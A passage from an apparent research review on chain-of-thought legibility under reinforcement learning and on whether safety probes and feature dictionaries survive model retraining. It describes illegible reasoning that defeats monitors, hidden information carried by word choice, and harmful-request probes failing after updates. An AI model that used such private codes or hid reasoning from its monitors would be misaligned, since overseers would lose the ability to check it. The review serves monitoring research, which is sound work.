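The drift measure rises much more when a model leaves out something people write than when it adds something strange. Suppose people solve a problem in one of two ways, each half the time. A model that writes the two solutions 90% and 10% of the time has a drift of 0.51. At 99.9% and 0.1%, the drift is 2.76, and if the model only ever writes one of them, the drift is infinite. A model that writes gibberish half the time and otherwise writes the two solutions equally often has a drift of only 0.69, so it counts as having drifted less than a model that always gives the same clear English solution.

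### Three theorems about what training permits

Sullivan and Koller compare RLVR with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce example solutions, including the reasoning. They represent an RLVR run as any sequence of models π₀, …, πₙ whose expected reward never falls. Their first theorem is that such runs have no limit on drift:

sup LD(πₙ) = ∞

where sup is the least upper bound over all such runs from a given starting model.

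The proof uses a hypothetical model π\* that always writes the reasoning people would be least likely to write, and then always gives the right answer. Each blended model πₙ follows the starting model π₀ a fraction 1/(n + 1) of the time and π\* the rest of the time. Every blend earns at least as much reward as π₀. As n grows, reasoning that people might plausibly write becomes vanishingly rare, so the drift grows without limit.

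The second theorem is that for SFT there is a finite number γ such that

sup LD(πₙ) ≤ γ

Here a run is a sequence in which the model's fit to the example solutions never gets worse. The examples are a fixed distance from human language, so a model that stays close to them can't be infinitely far from human language.

For the third theorem, let B(ε) be the set of all models with a drift of at most ε, and let R be the expected reward. Then for every ε ≥ 0 there is some δ > ε with

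max R over B(δ) > max R over B(ε)

However much drift a developer allows, allowing more makes a higher reward possible. The best possible model gives only the right answer. People sometimes give other answers, so this model's drift is infinite. Blending a little of it into the best model in B(ε) raises the reward. The blend must lie outside B(ε), because no model inside B(ε) has a higher reward than the best one there.

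These results show what training permits but don't establish what it usually does. The sequence in the first proof jumps from the starting model to a blend chosen to be as unlike human writing as possible, whereas actual training changes the weights in small steps. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge this and cite evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model. The drift would also become infinite if π\* always wrote the same lucid English proof, so "unbounded drift" need not mean unreadable text.

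The limit for SFT is also weaker than it sounds. According to the formula in the proof, if people would write even one text ten times as often as it occurs in the examples, γ is at least 9. A model could write gibberish more than 99.9% of the time and still have a drift below 9. SFT does discourage gibberish, because any probability the model gives to gibberish leaves less for the examples, but this effect doesn't come from the size of γ.

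The third theorem matters most for monitoring, because Sullivan and Koller take it to suggest that developers can't make reasoning easier to monitor without making models perform worse. But the extra drift can come entirely from the answers. Suppose people get a question right 80% of the time, whatever reasoning they write, and a model writes exactly the same mix of reasoning as people do. The model's drift is 0.43 if it is right 99% of the time and 0.88 if it is right 99.9% of the time, and it becomes infinite only at 100%.

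Sullivan and Koller acknowledge this, but argue that it would still be drift in an important sense. If people mostly reason their way to a wrong answer, and a model writes the same reasoning followed by the right answer, the reasoning must have come to mean something else to the model. That seems right, but the model could instead write the correct English reasoning that only a few people would manage. This would also count as drift from what people usually write, but an expert could read it easily.

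They have no experiment on the third theorem yet. The closest evidence they cite is from DeepSeek-R1's developers, who found that an early version, R1-Zero, was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. Adding a reward for keeping to one language made it more readable but slightly less accurate. However, Sullivan and Koller point out that bilingual people also mix languages, and anyone who knows both can follow the result. The loss of accuracy may therefore come from keeping to one language rather than from being understandable.

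### Three small models learn arithmetic

Sullivan and Koller expected drift to appear mainly when a task is new to a model. If the model can already solve the problems, training only has to make its existing habits more consistent. Otherwise the model has to find new behaviour, and they thought it might develop new uses of language in the process.

To test this, they trained three small models on GSM8K, a collection of school-level arithmetic word problems with written solutions. They trained each model five times with RLVR and five times with SFT, varying only the random starting conditions, for a total of 30 runs.

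The untrained models often answered a question, then invented another and answered that too. The program graded only the last answer, so a model could raise its score substantially just by learning to stop after the first answer. Sullivan and Koller therefore counted correct first answers separately, as a sign of what each model could already do.

| Share of problems correct | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
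|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, first of several answers | 6% | 2% | 41% |
| Untrained, last answer | 2% | 1% | 20% |
| After RLVR | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| After SFT | 32% | 24% | 63% |

Qwen could already solve about 61% of the problems, so roughly two-thirds of its improvement under RLVR came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma could solve only 8% and 3%, so most of their improvement was new.

Because P is unknown, Sullivan and Koller measured how well other models could follow the reasoning. They cut each solution at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length, and gave each piece to three other small models without the question. These readers had to guess the original model's final answer, whether or not it was correct. The scores below are areas under a curve, and they summarise the difference between the RLVR and SFT solutions across all ten cuts. A negative score means that the readers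 guessed better from the SFT solutions. "Matched" runs compare models with similar accuracy.

| Who guessed the answer | Runs compared | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three other models | Best | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| Three other models | Matched | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Other runs of the same kind | Best | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |
| Other runs of the same kind | Matched | −0.15 | −0.14 | 0.39 |

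The results fit the prediction. RLVR made the reasoning of Llama and Gemma harder to follow and made almost no difference to Qwen's. But Qwen is the only model for which the task was familiar, and it differs from the other two in many other ways. Training one model on both an easy task and a hard one would be a better test.

For the last two rows, the readers were the other four runs of the same model with the same kind of training. For both Llama and Gemma, the runs were worse at following one another after RLVR than after SFT. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run drifted in its own direction, so a model might not be able to monitor another with the same training.

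Each RLVR run may have developed its own code, but the comparison favours SFT because all of the SFT runs learned to imitate the same written solutions. The RLVR solutions might also just be harder for anyone to guess from, as the outside readers' scores suggest. If each run has its own code, it should follow its own partial solutions better than the other runs can when the question is hidden from all of them. Testing this would help show whether the five runs have private codes or just equally unhelpful styles.

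### What a reader's guess can show

A model can score lower on the partial-solution test without using any word in a new sense. After RLVR, Llama often restated the facts of a problem before calculating anything, so half of its solution could contain less of the calculation than half of a shorter one. The readers may also have learned the style of the GSM8K solutions in their own training.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, had used a similar test on 12 open models, most of them much larger. Using 84,000 pieces of reasoning about mathematics, science and legal-style logic puzzles, they measured how often two weaker models reached the correct answer when given part of the reasoning. More accurate models tended to help the weaker ones less, but the correlation was only −0.39, and adjusting for length hardly changed it. The most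 accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh of the 12 for helpfulness, while Kimi-K2-Thinking, one of the three most accurate, ranked first.

GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning was also concise and had the least repetition of the twelve, so it may have skipped steps that a weaker model needed. Skipped steps make reasoning harder to follow in any language, so the test does not show whether the words have changed meaning. The test is still useful because Roytburg and colleagues found some evidence that it predicts how well weak monitors can check mathematical and logical reasoning.

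In one problem, a man adopts a dog and takes it to a groomer who charges $100, less a 30% discount. After RLVR, Llama wrote that the cost of the dog was $100 and the cost after the discount was $70, then gave $70 as the cost of the grooming. The answer is right, but the problem never mentions the cost of the dog. Llama seems to have used "the dog" to mean the grooming until the last line.

In another problem, Lily has made 50 friends and Amy has made 20 more than Lily. Gemma correctly wrote that Amy had 70. It then wrote that "Lily's total friends" came to 50 + 50 = 100, and that the two girls together had 100 + 20 = 120. In English, the statement about Lily is false. But 100 is what the girls would have together if Amy had no extra friends, so adding 20 gives the right total. Either Gemma attached a misleading name to a useful number, or it made a mistake that didn't affect the answer. One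 solution isn't enough to tell which, but an interpreter could collect other comparisons in which Gemma writes about somebody's "total friends" and check whether the number is regularly twice that person's own count.

Sullivan and Koller checked that the models used their reasoning. When they replaced a solution with one of similar length written for another problem, the probability of the original answer fell by around 0.9 for Qwen after RLVR and around 0.4 for Gemma. This rules out that only the length mattered, but it doesn't show that the nouns mattered, because the replacement also had different numbers. Changing "dog" to "grooming" and keeping the numbers the same would test the words more directly.

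All of this drift is mild. The models have only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters (weights), and Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that these models wrote nothing as hard to read as some of the reasoning from leading models.

### Illegible passages in larger models

Text from larger models can be much stranger. 1a3orn quotes reasoning by OpenAI's o3 in which words such as "illusions", "vantage" and "disclaim" recur many times without forming a sentence. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a fragment from METR's evaluation of GPT-5 that includes the phrase "Ear illusions."

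Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) is the best-known study of illegible reasoning. According to Sullivan and Koller, Jose found illegible passages within otherwise valid reasoning, and models did considerably worse when the passages were removed. Sullivan and Koller infer that the text is legible to the model even if people can't read it.

Part of that evidence has since become doubtful. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist repeated Jose's test of DeepSeek-R1 using a different company to run the model. DeepSeek-R1 attempted 100 difficult science questions three times each, and another language model scored its reasoning for illegibility.

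| | Jose's host | New host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Reasoning scored 7 or higher | 20.3% | 0% |
| Answers correct | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Answers incorrect | 40.3% | 28.8% |

With the new host, the illegible text almost vanished and the answers improved. Hard questions might produce both gibberish and wrong answers, so nostalgebraist also compared the hosts on just the questions with the least legible reasoning in the original test. Answers to these were wrong 78% of the time on the original host and 48% on the new one. The most likely explanation is that the original host was running the model badly. If so, much of the gibberish came from the way R1 was hosted, not from something it had learned in training.

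Jose replied that this was convincing and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. Jose still thinks models get some use from illegible text, which might help them more than writing nothing, even if clear reasoning would help more. In a further test with 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, Jose found very little overall relationship between legibility and correctness, although on many individual questions clearer reasoning was associated with either better or worse results.

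The scoring is also uncertain. Jose had heard from others that the scoring model gave high illegibility scores to some reasoning that was only hard to follow. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes similar limitations and reports that researchers have seen illegible reasoning in OpenAI's models but have struggled to reproduce it in open ones.

### Private code, extra computation or residue

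If a model writes a passage that nobody can read and then gives the right answer, the passage might be in a private code, with regular meanings that the later steps use. 1a3orn describes how such a code could develop from words used in slightly unusual senses, as when o3 writes "watchers" for the people who might be reading its reasoning. An English speaker can work out this meaning from the context, but after many more such changes the text might become unreadable.

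The passage might also help even if its words mean nothing. Each extra token gives the network another round of computation, and later rounds can use the activations from earlier ones as well as the words, so almost any tokens might work. 1a3orn suggests that filler may also help a model break out of a repetitive line of thought.

Or the passage might be a useless residue of training. If a model happens to repeat a word after some good reasoning, RLVR reinforces the repetition along with the reasoning. 1a3orn compares this to an athlete who wins a few matches in red socks and keeps wearing them.

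Deleting the passage can't distinguish these possibilities by itself. Other changes to the text would do more:

| Change to the passage | Private code | Extra computation | Residue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | Worse answers | Worse answers | No change |
| Replace it with filler of the same length | Worse answers | Little change | No change |
| Translate it into English at a similar length | Little change | Little change | No change |
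| Alter one item according to the proposed code | Answer changes as predicted | No predictable change | No change |

Any of these changes may also disrupt a model simply because the altered text is unfamiliar. Jose raised this problem in a comment on 1a3orn's post before publishing the paper. An experimenter can allow for it by making the same changes to legible passages of equal length, or by first training the model further on altered text.

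Only the last row could show that an interpreter has found the right code. Suppose an interpreter concludes from many examples that "vantage" means "the tester may notice this". Replacing the word with that phrase should then not change the model's decision, and replacing it with "the tester won't notice this" should affect the decision as that phrase would in ordinary English. As with the relabelled digits, the interpreter should check this on passages that weren't used to work out the code. Jose reported a large loss of accuracy after deletion, which is evidence against pure residue but doesn't rule out the other two explanations.

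1a3orn also predicts that the words of a private language would follow the Zipf–Mandelbrot law, a pattern of word frequencies found in all human languages. The pattern is easy to check for, but finding it would be weak evidence of a private language, because the model learned its word frequencies from human text and might keep them even after the words stopped serving a purpose.

Gibberish in written reasoning may play different roles in different models. A comment on *Exploring reinforcement learning effects on chain of thought* predicts that some experiments will find gibberish that the model ignores, some will find gibberish that plain text can replace without loss, and some will find gibberish that the model needs. The same process could produce all three results if models gradually learn to use whatever text training has left them with.

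### Familiar words that change what they signal

A familiar word used in a new sense is easier to misread than gibberish, because gibberish is a visible sign that the ordinary English reading may be wrong. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies one example in detail, the word "wait". Reasoning models often write it before going back over a step, and some monitoring methods count it as a sign of doubt.

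Kou and colleagues found that reinforcement learning rarely introduces the word "wait". In 18 runs that started from models that hardly ever used it, accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but the word remained almost absent in 17. Models usually learn it from examples of reasoning in their training data. This supports Sullivan and Koller's view that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens existing habits, at least on tasks a model can partly do.

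Further training can change how a model uses the word "wait". In one run of the open model OLMo-3, the word's frequency rose from 4.9 to 12.4 per thousand tokens. To find out what it signalled, Kou and colleagues gave the model two versions of a partial solution, one correct and one with an arithmetic error, and recorded whether "wait" or a similar word followed within two sentences. After training, these words distinguished errors from correct steps more reliably, but the model was also more likely to write them when nothing was wrong.

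Suppose that a word such as "wait" follows 40% of errors and 10% of correct steps before training, and 70% and 25% afterwards. The word now separates errors from correct steps slightly better, by the standard measure. But if only one step in 20 contains an error, the chance that "wait" marks a real error falls from about 17% to 13%. A monitor that kept its old rule would catch more errors but raise many more false alarms. These figures are invented, but an interpreter could measure the real ones from the model's text alone and adjust the rule.

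Ordinary words might also carry extra information, as the "striped wing" score did. One commenter on 1a3orn's post notes that a plan can be firm, robust, sound, reliable, reasonable, accurate, clear or smart, and that choosing among these eight words could convey three bits without any reader noticing. 1a3orn replies that these words already differ in meaning in English, so a model has little reason to build a second code on top of them. *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs* treats such hidden messages separately from language drift, because the text still looks easy to monitor.

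There is still little evidence about the newest models. According to Kou and colleagues, earlier research found that o3's hard-to-read terms became more frequent during reinforcement learning, but that increase alone is consistent with a private code, extra computation or residue. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2026 study by Panfilov and colleagues that again found illegible text in the reasoning of leading models. They also mention that users have built tools to translate the style of Anthropic's Claude models into plain English. In their example, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" becomes "Only owners can merge," though a programmer could probably understand the original.

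*Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) reports a different tendency in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which appears to work out elementary steps internally and write down only the crucial ones. A monitor could understand every word and still be unable to check the argument. Learning a model's new vocabulary would not help, because the missing steps are not in the text.

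## Probes and feature labels applied to a model that has since been retrained

Activations have no public meaning, unlike the words in a chain of thought, which a model may or may not use in their usual sense. An interpreter therefore has to find out what activations stand for by studying a particular version of a model. Developers often retrain that version soon afterwards, for example to turn a *base model*, which has only learned to predict text, into a chat assistant (*post-training*), or to adapt an existing assistant to a new job. The interpreter's probes and labels then describe a model that people no longer use.

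Some developers use probes as monitors, for example to flag harmful requests. Training a new probe for every version of the model means collecting labeled examples and recording activations again, so they would like to keep using the old one.

### Rotation, shift and reversal

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the products and compares the total with a threshold. Geometrically, it measures how far the activation vector lies along one axis, so changes perpendicular to that axis don't affect the result.

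Suppose a layer has only two activations, so each state is a point on a plane. The probe's axis is horizontal, with its boundary at 0. Harmless requests average −2 on this axis and harmful ones +2, and individual requests scatter around these averages with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The probe classifies about 98% of requests correctly.

d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the two averages divided by the scatter, and here it is 4. Researchers also use the AUC, which is the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. If the scatter is bell-shaped, AUC = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

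Now suppose that retraining rotates all the states by 30°. The averages move to ±2 cos 30°, or about ±1.73, on the probe's axis and to ±1 on the vertical axis, which the probe ignores. The classes are still well separated. If retraining also adds 3 to every state's horizontal position, the averages become +1.27 and +4.73. Both are above 0, so the old probe labels nearly everything harmful, although the classes are as distinct as before.

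| Change | Averages on the probe's axis | Correct with the old boundary | AUC | What would repair the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2 and +2 | 98% | 0.998 | Nothing |
| Rotation by 30° | −1.73 and +1.73 | 96% | 0.993 | Little to repair |
| Rotation by 30°, shift of +3 | +1.27 and +4.73 | 55% | 0.993 | Moving the boundary to 3 |
| Rotation by 90° | 0 and 0 | 50% | 0.5 | A new axis |
| Reversal (180°) | +2 and −2 | 2% | 0.002 | Exchanging the two names |

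A new probe would be right 98% of the time in every row. The old probe is most misleading on the reversed states, because it is just as confident as before and almost always wrong. The AUC doesn't depend on the boundary, so it can't reveal a shift.

As with the wind device, none of these changes shows by itself whether the model still works.

### Probes that kept working

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, measured both the rotation and its effect on a probe. The study used four Qwen and Llama base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each had two successors, a chat model from the same developer and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base on 800,000 examples curated with its R1 model.

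Tsatsos trained a probe on each base model using XSTest, a collection of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words. For example, one safe prompt asks how to kill a Python process, and its unsafe counterpart asks how to kill a person. Tsatsos then applied each probe unchanged to the base model's successors. Every test used types of prompt left out of the probe's training data.

The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 30° to 35° in the reasoning models and by 17° to 34° in the chat models. Yet the AUC, which was between 0.88 and 0.93 on the base models, changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On a second set of prompts, from OR-Bench, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

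A 30° rotation leaves 87% of the separation between the classes, as in the example above. Cutting d′ from 2 to 1.73 lowers the AUC only from 0.92 to 0.89. The classes were also slightly further apart in the successor models, which made up for some of the loss. In the reasoning models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the available separation, more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the angles. Part of the rotation may have been in directions that don't affect the probes' output.

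Tsatsos also measured 38 directions unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt began with "How". Most had rotated about as much as the safety direction in the reasoning models, so the rotation was not specific to safety.

The probes' decision boundary was less reliable. On OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are benign, the probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% in the base models and 38% to 68% in the reasoning models. The AUC hardly changed, so the most likely explanation is that the probes' scores shifted relative to that boundary.

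Those false alarms also raise doubts about the original label. A classifier that saw only short sequences of letters from the text had an AUC of 0.73 on XSTest, well below the probes. On OR-Bench it scored 0.64 and the probes scored 0.67 to 0.84, so one model's probe was barely better. The probes rarely flagged ordinary instructions, so they had learned something about danger, but they also partly detected alarming language. Even before the retraining, "sounds harmful" would have been a more accurate label than "harmful".

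### Probes that failed, and how to realign them

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found much less stability. The paper is mainly about *decodability supervision*, extra training that keeps chosen content easy for probes to read. Dingeto fitted probes to small language models and then kept training the models. Within 1,500 more steps, the probes' accuracy fell to near chance. Probes also failed completely when Dingeto moved them between models that differed only in their random starting conditions.

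The information was still there, and Dingeto recovered it with an *affine map*, a kind of alignment map that can undo rotations, shifts, reversals and uneven stretching. If x is the old version's state for some text and x′ is the new version's state for the same text, the map consists of a table of numbers A and a list of numbers b such that

Ax′ + b ≈ x

To fit the map, an interpreter runs the same texts through both versions and records the pairs of states. The usual method is to choose the A and b that minimize the squared differences between Ax′ + b and x. The texts don't need to be labeled as harmful or harmless, because the target for each new state is the old state for the same text. The interpreter then applies the old probe to Ax′ + b instead of x′.

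In the two-dimensional example, suppose three texts had the states (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) before retraining and have (3, 0), (3.87, 0.5) and (2.5, 0.87) afterwards. The change in the first text's state gives the shift of 3, and the other two texts can then be used to find the 30° rotation. Subtracting the shift and rotating back returns these three states to their old positions. It also returns the harmful and harmless requests to +2 and −2, even if none of the three texts was about anything harmful.

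A layer with 256 activations would need at least 257 pairs, and more if the relationship is only approximate. Dingeto used about 7,000. The map restored the probes' original performance in all nine cases. A map that could only rotate the states recovered about half of the lost performance, so retraining must have stretched or skewed the states as well.

This repair requires the old version of the model, or at least its recorded states, and it preserves the old probe's faults. For example, a probe that flagged alarming language before it was realigned will still flag it afterward.

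It also can't restore information that the new states no longer contain. Dingeto tested a training method that pulled each state towards a reconstruction made from a written description of it. Newly trained probes failed too, though the model predicted text as well as before. The loss was milder when Dingeto stopped the extra training that had kept certain words easy to detect. New probes had detected these words with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99, but this fell to about 0.84 within 250 steps and 0.80 within 2,000, close to the level in a model never given the extra training. An interpreter who sees an old probe fail should therefore train a new one before concluding that the information has only moved.

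### Why one probe survives and another doesn't

The two results are compatible partly because the models changed by different amounts. Tsatsos started from large models that had already finished their main training, while Dingeto's models had at most 160 million parameters. But more training doesn't always produce more change. In a preliminary run by Tsatsos, the activations of models that had undergone only reinforcement learning had barely changed.

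The property a probe reads also affects how well it works after retraining. Tsatsos's probes made one broad distinction, but some of Dingeto's had to read particular details, such as which of 12 objects a character in a story was carrying. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) makes a more direct comparison by testing four kinds of probe on the same two models. Duan counted how often the AUC fell by at least 0.05 across 2,520 combinations of model, probe, layer and update.

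| Compared by | Case | Share with a large fall in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Update | Storing the weights with less precision | 2% |
| Update | LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | 43% |
| Update | LoRA on a model with less precise weights | 54% |
| Property | Unsafe requests versus safe ones that resemble them | 8% |
| Property | High stakes | 21% |
| Property | Harmful requests | 36% |
| Property | Personal information | 57% |

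Personal information is a narrow property because it depends on whether a few concrete details appear in otherwise similar text. Duan suggests that fine-tuning can displace such details more easily than broad distinctions. However, two of the seven fine-tuned versions had learned to handle personal information differently, which may have made the probe for it look especially fragile. Fine-tuning for safety had little effect on the probe for unsafe requests, so the purpose of the new training doesn't reliably predict which probes will fail.

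Harmfulness probes also failed more often in Duan's study than Tsatsos's results would suggest. The two studies used different prompts, and they read the model's states at different tokens. Tsatsos averaged the states over the last eight tokens of the request, while Duan used the state at the last token of the whole chat prompt, just before the reply. Retraining may change the state at that final token more, because the model prepares its answer there.

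Duan tried to repair 216 combinations, of which 111 had lost enough accuracy to need it. An alignment map fitted without tags repaired all 111, where a repair meant recovering at least half the loss or raising the AUC above 0.70. The map far exceeded this standard for the personal-information probes, restoring their AUC to between 0.853 and 0.861 after it had fallen by about 0.14 from 0.855. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs made the readings much worse, so the improvement depended on matching states for the same text.

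### Feature dictionaries

Instead of training a probe for one property, an interpreter can look for many recurring features at once. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns a dictionary of directions, called features, and describes each state as a sum of a few of them:

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Here each d is a feature's direction, each z is how strongly that feature is active, and most of the z values are zero. A dictionary can contain thousands of features, and a person or language model has to name each one from the texts that activate it most. Repeating this for every retrained model would take a lot of work.

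A dictionary made for a base model often describes the chat model quite well. Tsatsos cites a 2024 study in which Kissane and colleagues replaced a chat model's states with a dictionary's reconstruction of them and measured how well the model still predicted text. For Mistral-7B, the base model's dictionary preserved 98.85% of performance, compared with 99.01% for one made for the chat model. But for a small Gemma model, the base dictionary reconstructed the states poorly.

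A feature dictionary may still reconstruct a retrained model's states well even if its labels no longer fit. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) compared base and chat models from three families. By Tsatsos's account, they found that base dictionaries reconstructed the chat models' states only 7% to 8% less well, and that the features remained relevant but were active in different patterns. Galichin and colleagues conclude that tracking these changes may explain fine-tuning's effects better than searching for entirely new features.

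One way to follow them is to apply the same dictionary to every version. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) does this for a model at successive stages of training, and defines the drift of a feature f as

Δ_f = ā_f(T) − ā_f(0)

where ā_f(0) and ā_f(T) are its average activity before and after training. The paper also tracks the share of examples on which the feature is active. Both are necessary, because a feature that is active at strength 2 on 10% of texts has the same average as one that is active at strength 1 on 20%. Even together, they can miss a complete change of meaning. If a feature named "legal language" is now active on medical texts instead, equally often and equally strongly, neither number moves. The interpreter has to look at which texts activate the feature, and the paper does examine the words on which features are most active.

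A retrained model may need only a few new feature labels. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) found that when a Qwen model was fine-tuned on mathematical reasoning, most of the change was in a small subset of features. An interpreter could start by checking those. But a feature whose activity has changed may still have the right label. If a model has learned to write more equations, its "equation" feature should be active more often.

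### When the probe is right and the model is wrong

In all these studies, the probe or dictionary could fail while the model kept working. Sometimes a probe succeeds where the model's own answers fail. The model's internal state then contains the right information, but the model may be misreading it. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence of this, from six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions.

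In the main experiment, the models had to judge whether 300 short chat messages, 103 newspaper extracts and 238 textbook summaries, all in German, were by a person or an AI. Laubrock measured how strongly each model preferred the answer "AI" to "human" for each text, and calculated d′ from those preferences. A d′ of zero means the model did no better than guessing, and a negative value means it preferred "AI" more strongly for human texts than for AI ones.

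Probes on the models' internal states did well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper extracts and 3.70 for the summaries. The base models' answers scored between −0.68 and 1.64, with most near zero. Post-training lowered the score in 14 of 18 comparisons, by 0.34 on average. Other wordings of the question gave a similar average fall, although individual results varied a lot.

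The negative scores, such as Qwen3's −1.01 on the newspaper extracts after post-training, are the most informative. A clearly negative score requires something closer to a reversal, because a general preference for one answer leaves d′ unchanged. When Laubrock told the models that 80% of the texts were by AI instead of 20%, their preferences moved towards "AI" but d′ changed by only 0.14 on average. Most models gave nearly every text the same answer, so the reversal was in the strength of their preference rather than in many individual verdicts.

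This may not be a case of misreading. A simple word-frequency classifier did at least as well as the probes, and a probe trained on newspaper extracts ranked the chats the wrong way round. The models may therefore have had no single state that stood for AI authorship, only information about style that means different things in different kinds of text. Most post-trained models treated long words and nouns as signs of AI, but the AI-written chats contained more verbs than the human ones. The models seem more likely to have learned the wrong signs of AI writing than to have failed to read a clear internal signal.

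Laubrock tested this by putting solved examples in the prompt. Sixteen examples reliably improved the answers in 12 of 17 cases, so the models could use the information once the prompt showed which style went with which answer. But in all five comparisons between a base model and its post-trained version, the post-trained one still did worse. A mistaken belief, which examples could correct, therefore doesn't explain the effect of post-training.

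### Combining two versions of a model

Laubrock used *model stitching* to find where the change was. This method joins the lower layers of one version to the upper layers of another. It works without an alignment map when both versions come from the same base and their states are still similar enough. This is like connecting the wind device's new producer to its old reader.

The base version of the Apertus model had a d′ of 0.43 on the textbook summaries, which fell to −0.04 after supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training. A model combining the first eight layers of the base version with the other 24 layers of the fine-tuned version scored 0.59, while the opposite combination scored −0.50. The early layers therefore mattered most. The second combination scored worse than either original, so stitching layers together can also produce behavior that neither original has.

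A language model can be divided by token as well as by layer. It computes a state for every token at every layer, and later tokens can use the states of earlier ones. The tokens of the text can therefore act as the producer, and the tokens after it, which contain the question and the cue for the answer, can act as the reader. *Activation patching* tests the producer and reader separately by replacing the states at some tokens with those from the other version.

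| States replaced in Apertus at layer 16 | Base version (0.43) | Fine-tuned version (−0.04) |
|---|---|---|
| At the text | 0.43 | −0.11 |
| After the text | −0.42 | 0.41 |

Replacing the states of the text had almost no effect, while replacing the states after it transferred the whole difference in both directions. Laubrock found the same in OLMo 2, the other model he tested this way. This also helps explain the stitching result, because the early layers include the first steps that carry information from the text to the question.

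In OLMo 2, the states of the text didn't carry the difference at any of the 12 layers tested, which is consistent with a change only in the part of the model that reads those states. In Apertus, they carried roughly a quarter to two-thirds of the difference in some of the lower layers, so fine-tuning had also changed the part that produces them.

Probes moved between the base and post-trained versions showed a similar pattern. On average, d′ fell by no more than 0.15 at any depth at the tokens of the text, but by 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper layers at the last token. This supports the idea that Duan's probes failed more often than Tsatsos's partly because of where they read the model.

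### Negated statements

Laubrock found the opposite effect of post-training in a second task, which was to judge whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" are true. The table gives d′ for 748 pairs of negated statements. The highest possible d′ is 4.54.

| Model | Probe on the base version | Base version's answers | Post-trained version's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
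| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

The base versions of the two Gemma models seldom answered "True" or "False", so their scores are less reliable. The base version of Apertus is the clearest case. Its states separated the true statements from the false ones perfectly, so the information was there, but its answers ranked them the wrong way round, so it wasn't successfully using a new code. Both results are consistent with the model misreading its states, provided that the probe found information the model could have used rather than working out the answer itself.

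Patching gives some support for this. When Laubrock gave the base version of Apertus the fine-tuned version's states after the statement, 96% of the improvement appeared by layer 10. Giving it the fine-tuned states of the statement itself transferred at most 23%, so most of the repair was in the reader. In OLMo 2, the fine-tuned states of the statement alone produced 82% of the improvement at layer 12, with the base version doing everything else. Fine-tuning had largely changed the producer in this model, putting the statement into a form that the old reader could use, so a change on either side can fix a mismatch, as with the wind device.

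A probe's label can also be wrong from the start. In the same task, Laubrock trained a probe on simple statements without "not", and it separated true ones from false ones. On negated statements in the base versions of Apertus and OLMo 2, the same kind of probe scored −1.43 and −1.28. It seems to have detected whether the city and country belong together, which matches truth only when the statement isn't negated. After fine-tuning, a probe trained in the same way scored 3.05 and 0.69, so the label "true" was then more accurate.

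### Training a model to read its own states

Post-training may have helped with one task and harmed the other because of the examples it used. The fine-tuning data for OLMo 2 included 2,685 requests to judge whether something was true, but Laubrock found none to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text.

To test the effect of such examples, Laubrock fine-tuned copies of the base version of OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations. For some copies, he added about 2,000 questions about who had written a news article, with either correct or random answers. The table gives d′ for the models' own answers after fine-tuning.

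| Test texts | Conversations only | With correct answers | With random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New articles like those in training | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 |
| Newspaper extracts | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Chats | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Fine-tuning on a fairly small number of correct examples made the model's answers follow information that the base version already had. The answers also improved on newspaper extracts and textbook summaries from other sources, but on the chats they became worse than guessing. The chat answers followed the readings of a probe that Laubrock had trained on news in the base version, and that probe also ranked the chats wrongly. Fine-tuning had taught the model a rule for reading its states that worked for news but not for chats.

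A model can therefore misread its states because its training rewarded a reading that was correct only for the training examples. It is still unknown whether this caused the decline in the official post-trained models. OLMo 2's official fine-tuning used about 940,000 conversations and lowered d′ to about −0.5 on the newspaper extracts and textbook summaries, but fine-tuning on Laubrock's 20,000 conversations from the same collection left both scores close to the base version's.

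## Brain decoders facing neural activity that keeps changing

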